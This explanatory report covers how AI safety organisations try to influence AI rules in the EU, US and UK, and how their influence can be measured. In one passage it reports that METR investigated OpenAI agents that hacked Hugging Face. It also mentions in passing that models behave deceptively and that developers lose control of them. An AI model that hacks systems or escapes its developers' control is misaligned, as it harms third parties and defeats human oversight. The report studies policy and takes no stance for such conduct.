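# How AI safety organisations engage with regulators in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom

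## What is regulatory engagement, and how is its effect judged?

Regulatory engagement is work by people outside government to shape the rules that officials and legislators write, and how regulators apply them. AI safety organisations do this work for rules on advanced AI. They are non-profits, research institutes, evaluators and campaign groups whose main aim is to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or a system that its developers can no longer control. The term "AI safety organisation" excludes AI companies and government bodies, though both take part in the same debates.

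The subject grew quickly in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. That year, the EU was changing its draft AI Act to cover generative models, and governments met in Britain for the first AI Safety Summit, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Official attention has since shifted towards investment and competition. Even so, CSIS finds that laws and voluntary codes on frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, now contain much the same provisions: developers should publish a safety framework, assess the model's risks and take measures to reduce them.

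It is harder to say who brought this about. CSIS observes that the heaviest US state bills failed and that bills closer to existing industry practice became law. This might suggest that companies got the rules they wanted, but a safety organisation may have shaped part of that practice. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, prototyped a scheme in which developers scale up their safeguards as their models' measured capabilities grow, and it says many developers then adopted policies built on the idea. If METR's account is right, a law based on those policies also draws indirectly on a safety organisation's work. Counting meetings or reading the final text would not reveal that influence.

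Political scientists distinguish access from influence. A group has access if it can put its case to someone with a say in the decision. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, describes influence as an actor's ability to shape a decision in line with its preferences. A claim of influence is therefore a causal claim, and supporting it requires some idea of what officials would have decided without the actor.

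### The organisations

Evaluators run technical tests on AI models and report the results to developers, governments or the public. They include METR and Apollo Research, a London group that looks for deceptive behaviour in models. Policy institutes write analysis and propose provisions for officials to use. The Future Society does this in Brussels and internationally, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, works on extreme risks with the British government. Campaign groups try to persuade politicians and voters. ControlAI briefs parliamentarians, Encode began as a youth movement in the United States and now backs AI bills there, and the Future of Life Institute organised the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. These categories overlap, since METR also employs policy staff and the Future of Life Institute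 also publishes policy research.

Digital-rights and consumer groups are separate from AI safety organisations. They focus mainly on discrimination, surveillance, privacy and unfair treatment of customers, and many of them worked on algorithms long before anyone regulated frontier models. They sometimes work alongside safety organisations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment of the evidence on AI risks, lists the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, The Future Society and SaferAI among its civil society reviewers, together with the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation. At other times the two groups compete for the same officials' attention. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, and other civil society representatives urged the 2023 summit to focus on AI's risks to people's rights, in a statement cited in *Stakeholder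 Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025).

This competition can affect what a rule covers. According to CSIS, the current US state bills define catastrophic risk by high thresholds of deaths or economic damage, while the EU's approach also covers rights violations and environmental harm. A safety organisation might count the narrower definition as a success, but a rights group probably would not.

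### Three legal settings

In the European Union, engagement concerns a binding statute, the AI Act, which the EU enacted in June 2024. The Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and adds further duties for the most capable models, which it classes as having "systemic risk". A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how providers can show that they comply. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the providers. A group can therefore seek a change in the statute, in the Code or in the way the AI Office uses its powers, and success in one does not guarantee success in the others.

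The United States had no federal statute on frontier models at the end of June 2026, when CSIS's analysis ends. California and New York had passed their own laws, and the Trump administration was seeking a federal law that would displace state laws on the same subject, which is known as preemption. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, works through agreements with developers. American groups have to divide their effort between pressing for stronger state laws and trying to stop Congress from overriding existing ones.

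In autumn 2026 Britain still had no frontier AI law that British groups could try to amend or have enforced. They could ask for a bill, or try to influence what the AI Security Institute (AISI) studies and what ministers do with its findings. AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute, is a government research body that tests frontier models and has no regulatory powers. A minister's promise or a new line of AISI research may matter a good deal, but neither binds developers.

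### Routes to a rule

Safety organisations use eight main routes: formal comment, appointment as experts, drafting, testing, briefing legislators, public campaigns, election spending and litigation.

Formal comment is the most open form of engagement. In US federal rulemaking, an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites anyone to respond in writing, and must consider the responses before it issues the final version. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Comments from civil society organisations contained about 2.3 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. This difference doesn't show how officials used the evidence, but there is some reason to think that evidence helps. In a survey the paper cites, 115 former Environmental Protection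 Agency officials valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Earlier research cited in the paper found that mass-comment campaigns have little measurable effect on final rules.

An organisation gets closer to the text when its members are appointed to help draft it. Kroet (2025) reports for Euronews that the Commission appointed thirteen experts to draft the Code of Practice. Far more people commented on the Code than drafted it, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) puts the number of stakeholders at more than a thousand over nine months. An appointed expert can choose the wording, but she may have to set aside her own organisation's demands to remain a neutral chair.

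Testing gives officials evidence they may be unable to produce themselves. METR has a technical assistance contract with the AI Office on methods for assessing loss-of-control risks, and it works with AISI in Britain. Some of METR's work starts with a company or an incident and reaches regulators only afterwards. Its recent publications include an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic and an investigation of how OpenAI's agents behaved when they hacked Hugging Face.

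The remaining routes are more openly political. Groups brief legislators in private and give evidence at hearings. They run public campaigns so that legislators also hear from constituents, and they spend money on elections to influence who is elected. They can also challenge a government decision or a company's conduct in court, or file a supporting brief in someone else's case.

Dür's survey of the lobbying literature covers most of this under direct lobbying, "outside" lobbying through public opinion, and influence over who gets to decide. He adds what he calls structural power, which safety organisations mostly lack. Businesses have it when governments adjust policy for fear that they will invest elsewhere, so an AI company can benefit without lobbying.

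### Five stages of influence

A group can have plenty of meetings and no effect, or win a clause that legislators delete a month later. It helps to separate five stages:

1. Access to decision-makers. The group gets a meeting, a seat on a panel or a contract. Registers and calendars often record this, so it is the easiest stage to count. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, reported that 78% of high-level Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests.
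2. Uptake in a draft. Something the group asked for appears in a working text.
3. Adoption in a final rule. The provision is still there when the legislature or agency finishes.
4. Survival of later changes. Legislators do not repeal, delay or weaken the provision, and no higher law displaces it.
5. Enforcement. A regulator applies the provision, and a developer does something it would not otherwise have done.

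Agencies can cite a comment without changing the rule in response. In Love's study of 854 US federal rules from 2017 to 2023, cited by Tran and colleagues, roughly two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject. Love attributes this to agencies building a record that would stand up in court, so a safety organisation named in a rule's preamble can conclude only that the agency read its comment.

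Groups do not always move through the stages in order. For *Beyond Code*, a student research report, Ki, Long and colleagues (2024) interviewed six people from civil society organisations that had taken part in making the EU AI Act or the Council of Europe's AI convention. Technical language, lack of money and the influence of private-sector interests made formal participation difficult, but the report argues that groups could still affect policy by setting the agenda and raising public pressure. Six interviews are weak evidence, but this kind of influence is plausible, and a meetings register would not record it.

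### Preference attainment

The simplest measure of influence is a count. List what a group asked for, see how much of it the final rule contains, and divide:

attainment = requests met ÷ requests made

More elaborate versions put positions on a scale. Dür describes a study of 15 European Commission proposals in which Schneider and Baltz compared each group's ideal outcome *G* with the initial position *M₀* of a country's lead ministry and the country's final position *M₁*. Their influence score was |*G* − *M₀*| − |*G* − *M₁*|, which is how much closer the national position moved to the group's ideal outcome. If a group wants 9 on a ten-point scale and the position moves from 4 to 6, the score is 5 − 3 = 2.

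Judging influence by outcomes captures secret lobbying as well as public lobbying, and researchers can apply the method to many rules at once. But a group may get what it wanted for reasons unrelated to its efforts. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) reports on a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities during the Covid-19 pandemic, in which larger organisations reported getting more of what they wanted even when they lobbied little. Safety organisations are mostly small, so public opinion and officials who already agreed with them are more likely confounders than size. Dür warns that anyone who ignores public opinion may overestimate the influence of a group whose position is popular.

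The count also depends on how a group writes its requests, since asking for things that are already certain raises its score. It gives every request equal weight, so a group that wins one request in ten scores 10% whether the win was important and the losses trivial or the reverse. Dür gives the example of a group that succeeds on 20% of issues, which are all the issues it cares about.

Defensive work produces the opposite error. Suppose the position in the scale example had stayed at 4, but industry opposition would have pushed it to 2 without the group's work. The group would score zero despite making a difference of two points. Researchers also have to choose whether to account for the reversion point, the situation that would apply if negotiations failed and no new rule passed. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) found that this choice affects assessments of success.

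### Comparing successive drafts

In draft comparison, a researcher goes through successive versions of a text to see what changed and when, and whether each change moved the text towards or away from a group's submission. The researcher does not count requests that officials had already written into the earlier version.

Costa, Gilmore and colleagues (2014), in *Quantifying the influence of the tobacco industry on EU governance*, did this by computer for the EU's Tobacco Products Directive. They assigned a value of 0 to eight tobacco industry documents and 1 to five documents from health groups. A program then scored each word by how its frequency differed between these documents. For example, the root "health" made up an average of 1.71% of words in the health groups' texts and 0.87% in the industry's. If each side were a single text with these averages, the root would score 1.71 ÷ (1.71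 + 0.87), or about 0.66. The program averaged the word scores across each EU text, weighting them by frequency, and the researchers rescaled the results. The Commission's 2010 consultation paper scored 0.52, its 2012 proposal 0.45 and the final 2014 law 0.40, so the vocabulary moved closer to the industry's at each stage.

The shift in wording came with concessions on policy. The Commission dropped plain packaging, and the Parliament and Council later cut the size of pictorial health warnings from 75% to 65% of the pack. But Costa and colleagues claim only an association with industry lobbying, and they acknowledge that the first text may have been so close to the health groups' position that industry pressure could only move it one way. Their word counts also give reason for caution about the scores. The root "econom" rose from nothing in the consultation paper to 0.25% of words in the final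 law, well above the 0.14% in the industry's documents. Lobbying probably doesn't explain all of that rise, and some of it may come from the difference between a consultation paper and a law.

Reading clauses by hand avoids the vocabulary problem. CSIS traced a duty on frontier developers to hire outside evaluators through two state bills. California legislators added the duty to S.B. 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final text. New York's RAISE Act contained the duty at first, but not when it was signed. An organisation that had asked for the duty could truthfully report uptake in a draft of both bills, but not adoption in either law. Comparing drafts shows when the text changed, but establishing who caused the changes requires other evidence.

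Comparing drafts also misses early influence. *David and Goliath* (2019), a study of privacy lobbying in the EU, describes the consultation before any amendments as typically the core of the lobbying effort. If a group persuades officials at that stage, its idea is already in the first published draft, and a researcher who starts from that draft gives the group no credit.

Legal form is another rival explanation. In *What Survives Legalisation?*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Lake (2026) compared submissions to the Commission's 2020 consultation on AI with the AI Act as adopted. Ideas about oversight, regulatory design and administrative responsibility persisted more visibly than broad ethical or strategic claims. Lake attributes this to "institutional filtering", in which drafters keep ideas already framed as duties because laws must contain duties that someone can enforce. On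 that account, a group that asks for incident reports within a fixed number of days will appear more influential than one that asks for AI to serve humanity, even if officials listened to both equally. Lake measures correspondence between texts and does not claim to prove the mechanism.

### Process tracing

Process tracing follows one request through the documents and testimony, from the day the group made it to the decision. The researcher asks who received the request, what they did with it, and whether some other pressure explains the result as well or better. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts the evidence by how much it would settle:

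| Test | If the evidence is there | If it is not | An invented AI-policy case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straw in the wind | The claim looks more relevant | The claim weakens slightly | The official who wrote the clause attended the group's workshop |
| Hoop | The claim stays alive | The claim fails | The group made its request before the clause appeared |
| Smoking gun | Strong confirmation | The claim weakens somewhat | An internal memo gives the group's submission as the reason for the clause |
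| Doubly decisive | The claim holds and its rivals fail | The claim fails | A complete record of the decision that would have to name its cause, and names only the group |

Most public claims of influence rest on "straw-in-the-wind" evidence, which makes an explanation more plausible but doesn't confirm it. BetterEvaluation, a resource site for people who evaluate programmes, notes that "doubly decisive" evidence, which confirms one explanation and rules out the others, is rarely available. Collier's 2019 addendum adds that rival explanations can both be true. A safety organisation's memo and a company's public support may both have helped a clause to pass, and the researcher then has to ask whether either would have been enough on its own.

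Gaps in the record usually make process tracing understate influence. If a decisive conversation took place in private, a strict researcher finds a missing link and concludes that there was no influence. Interviews can fill the gap, but Dür points out that lobbyists have reasons to claim credit and officials have reasons to deny that anyone swayed them. Surveys of reputation have the same weakness. On European trade policy, non-governmental organisations and business lobbyists each complained that the other side had the influence. A safety organisation's account of its own achievements deserves similar caution, whether the organisation claims much influence or little.

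The method is slow, so researchers apply it to few cases, and they tend to choose well-publicised disputes. Dür recommends combining methods, because attainment tends to overestimate influence and process tracing tends to underestimate it. He admits that nobody has a rule for what to do when the results conflict.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a safety organisation comments on a draft law and makes ten requests. The final law includes six of them, and the organisation announces that legislators adopted 60% of its recommendations.

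| What remains | Requests | Share of the ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the final law | 6 | 60% |
| Also absent from the draft when the group commented | 2 | 20% |
| Also requested by no one else on the public record | 1 | 10% |

Four of the six changes were already in the draft, so the comment cannot have put them there. A parliamentary committee had also asked for one of the other two. Only the remaining change can be attributed to the group alone, and only provisionally, since a company or another ministry could have asked for it in private.

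This subtraction can understate the group's effect. The group may have suggested some of the four earlier clauses to officials before the draft existed, or its comment may have stopped an opponent from getting them removed. The committee may also have taken its request from the group's briefing, though the dates would rule this out if the committee published first.

For the one remaining change, the researcher would first check that the group's submission reached the drafters before they altered the text. She would then look for a memo, email or marked-up draft that connects the two, and for signs that anyone else pressed the same point. Freedom-of-information requests sometimes produce such documents, and several of the stakeholder documents that Costa and colleagues scored were obtained that way. If she finds no such evidence, the cause of the change remains unknown, and the group can claim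 only that it asked for something that later became law.

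## Which routes into EU rule-making are open?

The AI Act divides decisions among several institutions, and most routes open to outsiders lead to only one of them. The Act itself can be amended only if the European Commission proposes a change and the European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the member states sit, agree on a text. In spring 2026 their negotiators talked for hours about delaying parts of the Act and left without a deal, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. The main sticking point was how to treat machinery and medical devices. They reached a deal later, and the amendments took effect that summer. A group that wants to change the Act's text therefore needs allies among members of the European Parliament (MEPs), in national ministries and in the Commission.

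Under the existing statute, the Commission has most of the power. It writes guidelines and templates, and its AI Office gained full powers over general-purpose AI models in August 2026. Since then, providers have had to answer the Office's requests for information and, where necessary, give it access to their models. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, explained these powers in June in answer to an MEP's question about staffing. Forty of the Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. MEPs have no vote on individual enforcement decisions, but they can get this kind of information from the Commission. The European Parliament also has a working group on the Act's implementation, whose co-chairs report back to committee.

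The AI Board consists of senior representatives of the Commission and all the member states (European Commission, *Artificial Intelligence Board kicks off work on uptake of AI*, 2024). It advises on how to apply the Act and on AI policy more widely, but it does not decide cases against companies. Outside groups have no seats, so they usually have to approach it through a national ministry. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, reports that the Board endorsed rules for electing a chair to a two-year term at its tenth meeting, on 18 November 2026. Ireland chaired that meeting because it held the Council's rotating presidency.

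National authorities supervise many of the AI systems that companies and public bodies use, such as software that ranks job applicants. Some countries were late in setting this up. Ireland's enforcement bill was still going through parliament in June 2026, according to *Keeping Pace with the AI Act* by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The 2026 amendments also centralised enforcement of the rules on general-purpose AI in the AI Office. An organisation concerned mainly with frontier models therefore has less reason to lobby 27 national authorities than one concerned with, say, police use of facial recognition.

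### The Scientific Panel

The Scientific Panel is the most direct formal route for a technical warning about a frontier model. The Commission appointed its 60 independent experts on 1 June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They advise the AI Office on general-purpose models and can help national authorities on request. Zenner, who advises an MEP and knows the Act well, called the panel one of Europe's most influential digital governance bodies in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025), but he wrote that before it had any members.

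Experts sit on the scientific panel in a personal capacity, so a METR researcher can hold a seat but METR itself cannot. Applications were open from 16 June to 14 September 2025, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an explainer on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which the Future of Life Institute runs. Terms last two years and are renewable. The Commission keeps a reserve list of qualified applicants to fill vacancies. Anyone who missed the call may have to wait until 2028.

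The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits each country to three nationals on the scientific panel and requires at least four-fifths of the members to come from the EU or from Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. That left at most 12 of the 60 seats for people from other countries. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 11 such members, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

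The regulation bars experts from having a job or contract with an AI provider that could affect their independence. It has no equivalent rule about working for groups that campaign about AI risk, but every expert must publish a declaration of interests and commit to acting in the public interest. Safety researchers are well represented among the experts. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, was the founding executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and the vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, has led The Future Society. Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, is also a member.

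A company could reasonably object to this, because the panel advises on enforcing the frontier rules, and The Future Society is one of three groups behind an open letter, which Uuk summarises, urging EU leaders to enforce those rules in full. But few people outside developers and safety organisations have tested frontier models, so a panel that excluded both would probably know much less about the models.

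The panel's main power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office about a particular model. It works as follows:

1. Members may start preparing an alert on their own initiative. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, they need reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that it meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a count of the arithmetic involved.
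2. They may gather evidence from outside. If at least three members ask, the chair can have the panel's secretariat organise a hearing with stakeholders. The secretariat must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded.
3. The panel votes. An alert needs a simple majority of all the members, which is 31 if all 60 seats are filled.
4. The panel sends the alert through a secure interface, with the provider's contact details, the relevant facts and its reasons. It can later correct or withdraw the alert.
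5. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act. If it asks for more information, it does not treat the alert as complete until the information arrives.
6. The Office either closes the alert or, after informing the AI Board, uses its powers. It can demand documents, evaluate the model or request measures from the provider. If it acts, a rapporteur and two contributors advise the Commission on the measures.

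According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, an alert can also lead the Commission to designate a model as having systemic risk. The provider would then also have to assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. This matters most for a model that falls below the training-compute threshold but is more capable than expected.

An alert does not oblige the AI Office to do anything about the model. Under the Act, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, and the implementing regulation does not require the Office to explain why it closed one. The panel has a stronger right to an explanation when it asks for documents. If at least a third of the members agree (20 of 60), a rapporteur can ask the AI Office to have the Commission demand information from a provider. The Office has two weeks to process the request and must give reasons if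 it refuses.

Even if the Office agrees, only the rapporteur and contributors see the documents, and only for a limited time. They must promise to use the documents solely for the stated task, so an expert who works for an evaluator cannot share them with colleagues there.

No alert appears to have become public by early December 2026. That is weak evidence that the panel has issued none, because the regulation does not list alerts among the things the secretariat must publish, and experts sign confidentiality declarations. The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative are apparently unpaid, which may also discourage alerts.

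The panel has had some effect without issuing an alert. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of models, how far people can still monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors with little or no human involvement. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. This goes beyond the access stage of influence, because some of the experts' input reached an official demand to a company. But the Commission has not identified which questions came from the panel, and its officials might have asked the same ones anyway.

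On 23 November the panel met in person for the first time. The AI Office briefed members on its first enforcement actions and invited them to suggest topics. Members then discussed what their initial work should cover in five areas: evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks, weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control. Much of this is close to what safety organisations already work on, so their research could plausibly inform the panel's advice even if none of their staff are members.

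### The Advisory Forum

The Advisory Forum is the Act's general body for organised interests. Article 67 establishes it to advise the AI Board and the Commission, and requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial members (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 67*). The Commission chose 174 members from more than 700 applications (European Commission, *AI Advisory Forum*). They serve for two years and can renew once. Permanent members include the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity and its three standards organisations. The AI Office can invite others as observers.

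The Forum is much weaker than the panel. It gives opinions and recommendations when the Board or the Commission asks for them, and has no equivalent of the panel's qualified alert. A member can raise a concern about a dangerous model in a meeting, but this does not require the AI Office to decide within two weeks how to respond.

Setting up the Forum took so long that it missed much of the work it was meant to advise on. Applications closed in September 2025. In April 2026, with no members announced, 30 organisations and five individual researchers wrote to Lucilla Sioli, head of the AI Office. They said they had asked for a timetable several times and had not received enough information, according to Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*. The signatories welcomed the Office's occasional consultations but considered them less predictable and representative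 than a permanent forum. By July, the Forum had missed the chance to advise on the guidelines on prohibited and high-risk systems and on the amendment of the Act itself, according to *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which had coordinated the letter.

The Commission appointed the Forum on 1 June, within two months of the letter. The letter may have helped, but a shared timetable explains the timing at least as well. The Commission appointed the Scientific Panel on the same day, though the letter had not asked for that, and the calls for both bodies had closed in September 2025. An internal message showing that the Commission moved the date after receiving the letter would be much better evidence of the letter's influence, but none is public.

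The signatories were mostly digital-rights, consumer and equality groups, such as Amnesty International, BEUC and the European Disability Forum. None of the safety organisations described earlier signed. On 16 November, Forum members elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology's European branch (CDT Europe), which had signed the letter, as co-chair for non-commercial members. Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese predictive analytics company, became co-chair for commercial members. Lázaro Cabrera's election continued the division between rights advocates and safety organisations, since people from safety research lead the panel.

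Members also adopted rules of procedure at that meeting, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The AI Office briefed them on its enforcement work, recent AI incidents and the automation of AI research. It then presented possible subjects for advice, and members split into groups to discuss AI companions or AI agents. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Moës attended to explain the work of the panel, which can issue an alert, so Forum members at least have a chance to pass concerns on to it.

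ECNL counts 36 of the Forum's 174 members, about 21%, as representatives of registered non-profits, and asks whether the Forum will become "another lobbying avenue for AI businesses". The figure only partly supports that worry, because academic members are not commercial either and may not be in the count, although some registered non-profits could be industry associations. ECNL also has a stake, since one of its staff, Karolina Iwańska, is a member. Its question about voting and working groups was fair in July, when the Forum had no rules of procedure.

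### Technical standards

The Act states many requirements in general terms, such as a duty to manage risk or to ensure human oversight, and technical standards fill in the detail. A company that follows a "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, provided the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. The wording of a standard can therefore affect what companies do as much as that of the Act.

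Two private associations, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards at the Commission's request. Their members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. Its working groups prepare drafts, the national bodies collect comments and vote, and the Commission assesses the result before giving it legal effect.

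A non-profit normally joins through the national body of the country where it works. It applies to the national "mirror committee", which follows JTC 21 and agrees the country's position. The national body can then nominate the non-profit's expert to a European working group. Fees and conditions vary by country. The expert can propose wording directly, but the national bodies hold the votes and can reject wording that the working group's experts support. EU law also lets recognised European groups for consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses take part without going through a national body, but they have no vote.

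Taking part in standards work mainly requires time. The Commission first asked for the AI standards by April 2025, and JTC 21 missed the date. A group that joined at the start would by then have been paying someone to follow drafts for about four years. Large companies can spread that cost over many products. In *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society*, ECNL's report for the European AI & Society Fund, Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues (2024) urged funders to pay for coordination on standards and to match technical experts with civil society groups.

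Critics also object to the secrecy. Working drafts circulate among participants, the public can usually comment only at the enquiry stage, and the standards bodies charge for many finished documents. In a court case about four standards on toys and nickel, the Commission argued that releasing them free of charge would harm the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which hold copyright and depend partly on sales. The Court of Justice ruled against the Commission in March 2024, holding that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there was an overriding public interest in releasing these four. The ruling should help groups that want to read finished AI standards, but it does not give them access to the meetings where new ones are written.

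JTC 21 has so far been a lower priority for organisations that work only on frontier models, because the Commission's request concerned high-risk systems, such as AI used in recruitment. Providers of general-purpose models can rely on the Code of Practice until a harmonised standard covers their duties. If the Commission asks for such a standard, groups with no experience of the committee will start well behind the companies.

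### Consultations, complaints and whistleblower reports

Anyone can answer a public consultation, and it takes a small group days rather than years. Uuk describes one that was open in early December 2026 and closes on 15 January 2027. It covers a template for assessing how a high-risk AI system affects people's fundamental rights. Once the Commission finalises the template, all organisations required to carry out these assessments must use it, so a useful comment could affect thousands of them. Such a comment would do little to address the risk of losing control of a frontier model.

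Under its guidelines, the Commission should publish a summary of the replies to a public consultation. Respondents have no general right to an answer on each point, and the Commission does not have to adopt a proposal even if most of them support it. As with comments to US agencies, a mention in the summary proves only that someone read the submission.

Any person or organisation that suspects a breach of the Act can complain to the national authority that supervises the AI system. The authority must take the complaint into account, but this does not give the complainant a right to an investigation. Iwańska and colleagues advised groups in 2024 to press authorities to give complainants feedback, which suggests that they did not expect authorities to do so automatically.

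The formal right to complain is narrower for general-purpose models. The Act gives it to "downstream providers", companies that build their own AI systems on someone else's model. A safety organisation that finds a dangerous flaw does not have this right, though it can still send its evidence to the AI Office. It might do better to find an affected company willing to lodge the complaint, or to persuade members of the Scientific Panel to pursue an alert.

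By August 2026, when enforcement began, the Commission had introduced an online complaint tool and a separate whistleblower tool, both with confidentiality measures, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Whistleblowers can supply evidence that outside groups usually lack, such as an internal test result that contradicts a public safety claim. EU law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act that they learned of through their work. A safety organisation cannot report such breaches on behalf of a company's staff, but it can explain the procedure to them or help them find a lawyer.

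### What keeps small organisations out

The April 2026 letter gives the clearest recent account of the barriers. The signatories wrote that, in the Forum's absence, many discussions took place mainly between the AI Office and the AI Board. Contributing often required established contacts, knowledge of the institutions and closeness to Brussels. Funding was also uncertain, and groups could not set aside staff time without knowing when a process would start. The signatories wanted a seat on the Forum, so they had an interest in stressing these difficulties, but the interviews by Ki and colleagues found similar problems with money and technical language.

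Expertise is also scarce. Iwańska and colleagues found that many civil society groups lacked the technical skills for some of the research needed to implement the Act. They asked funders to support organisations whose representatives won places on the Forum or the panel. They also warned that groups focused on "existential" harms could draw policymakers' attention away from harms that people already suffer. Rights groups' proposed remedies would therefore not necessarily help safety organisations. A safety group with technical staff may find the panel's subject matter easy but still be too small to follow the Forum, JTC 21 and the consultations at once.

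The Commission has removed some of these obstacles. The Forum now exists, with rules and a co-chair for non-commercial members, and people could join its November meeting remotely. The Commission reimburses panel members' travel and pays for the work it requests from them. It has also adopted a Civil Society Strategy, and the April signatories cited that strategy's principles of predictability, transparency and inclusivity to the AI Office. These measures mostly help people who already have a place. A group without one can answer consultations from anywhere, but it still has to pay someone to attend meetings if it wants to follow the drafting of a standard.

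## Did engagement shape the EU's rules for general-purpose AI?

The AI Act that the Commission proposed in April 2021 had no chapter on general-purpose models, which safety organisations in Brussels now mainly work on. Legislators added one over the next two and a half years but left much of the detail to a Code of Practice, which 13 experts drafted between September 2024 and July 2025. Safety organisations worked on both the chapter and the Code, as did companies with far more money, several national governments and, towards the end, the US administration.

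### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The 2021 proposal classed AI systems by their intended purpose. Software for ranking job applicants was high-risk, for example, while a spam filter was not. A model that could do both didn't fit this scheme. In its August 2021 response, the Future of Life Institute asked legislators to cover general-purpose systems and make developers assess all foreseeable uses, not just one stated purpose.

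In November 2021 Slovenia, which then held the Council presidency, circulated a text under which supplying a general-purpose system would not by itself bring a company under the Act. France took over the presidency in January 2022 and in May proposed that general-purpose systems should meet some of the requirements for high-risk systems if customers might use them for high-risk purposes. The Council adopted a version of this on 6 December 2022, but left the Commission to settle later how the requirements would apply.

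Companies wanted the duties to fall on whoever used a model for a risky purpose, and Google and Microsoft argued for this to EU officials. OpenAI told the officials in a 2022 paper that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system.

OpenAI released ChatGPT less than a week before the Council adopted its position. The European Parliament was still working on its own position, which went further than the Council's. In June 2023, Parliament voted for separate duties for developers of "foundation models", its term for large models trained on broad data. These developers would have to identify and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. That September, The Future Society proposed tiers of duties, with stricter ones for more capable models.

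The most serious opposition came in November 2023, while Parliament and the Council were negotiating the final text. France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead, at first without sanctions. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, two start-ups that built such models, had lobbied against stricter rules. The Future of Life Institute and other safety groups campaigned to keep binding duties in the law.

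Negotiators reached a deal that December, after 36 hours of talks. It required all providers of general-purpose models to meet documentation and copyright duties, and set further safety duties for those whose models pose systemic risk. It also provided for a voluntary code. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory with the German group LobbyControl, concludes that the deal severely weakened most of the binding obligations. That criticism is reasonable if the deal is compared with Parliament's text. But the three governments had wanted no binding obligations at all, and the policy brief *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) reports that the Commission can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

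The Future of Life Institute made its request nine months before the French text, so the request could have influenced it. The claim that it did passes what Collier calls a hoop test, which a claim must pass to remain plausible but which does not prove it. Corporate Europe Observatory writes that ChatGPT put the subject on the political agenda. That fits Parliament's stronger duties better than the Council's earlier ones, and it cannot explain the French text, which was written before ChatGPT existed. However, GPT-3 had been available since 2020, and officials could see for themselves that such models did not fit the proposal. No public document gives the institute's submission as the reason for the change, so the institute can claim at most that it asked early and got much of what it asked for.

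The campaign of late 2023 is even harder to assess, because it aimed to prevent a change. Parliament had already voted for binding duties, and its negotiators had their own reasons to defend them. France's change of position also complicates the assessment. France had proposed duties as president of the Council in 2022, but a year and a half later it was trying to remove them. One plausible explanation is the founding of Mistral in April 2023. Another is that the 2022 text was never French policy, since a country holding the presidency is supposed to broker agreement among the others.

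### Who could reach the Code's drafters

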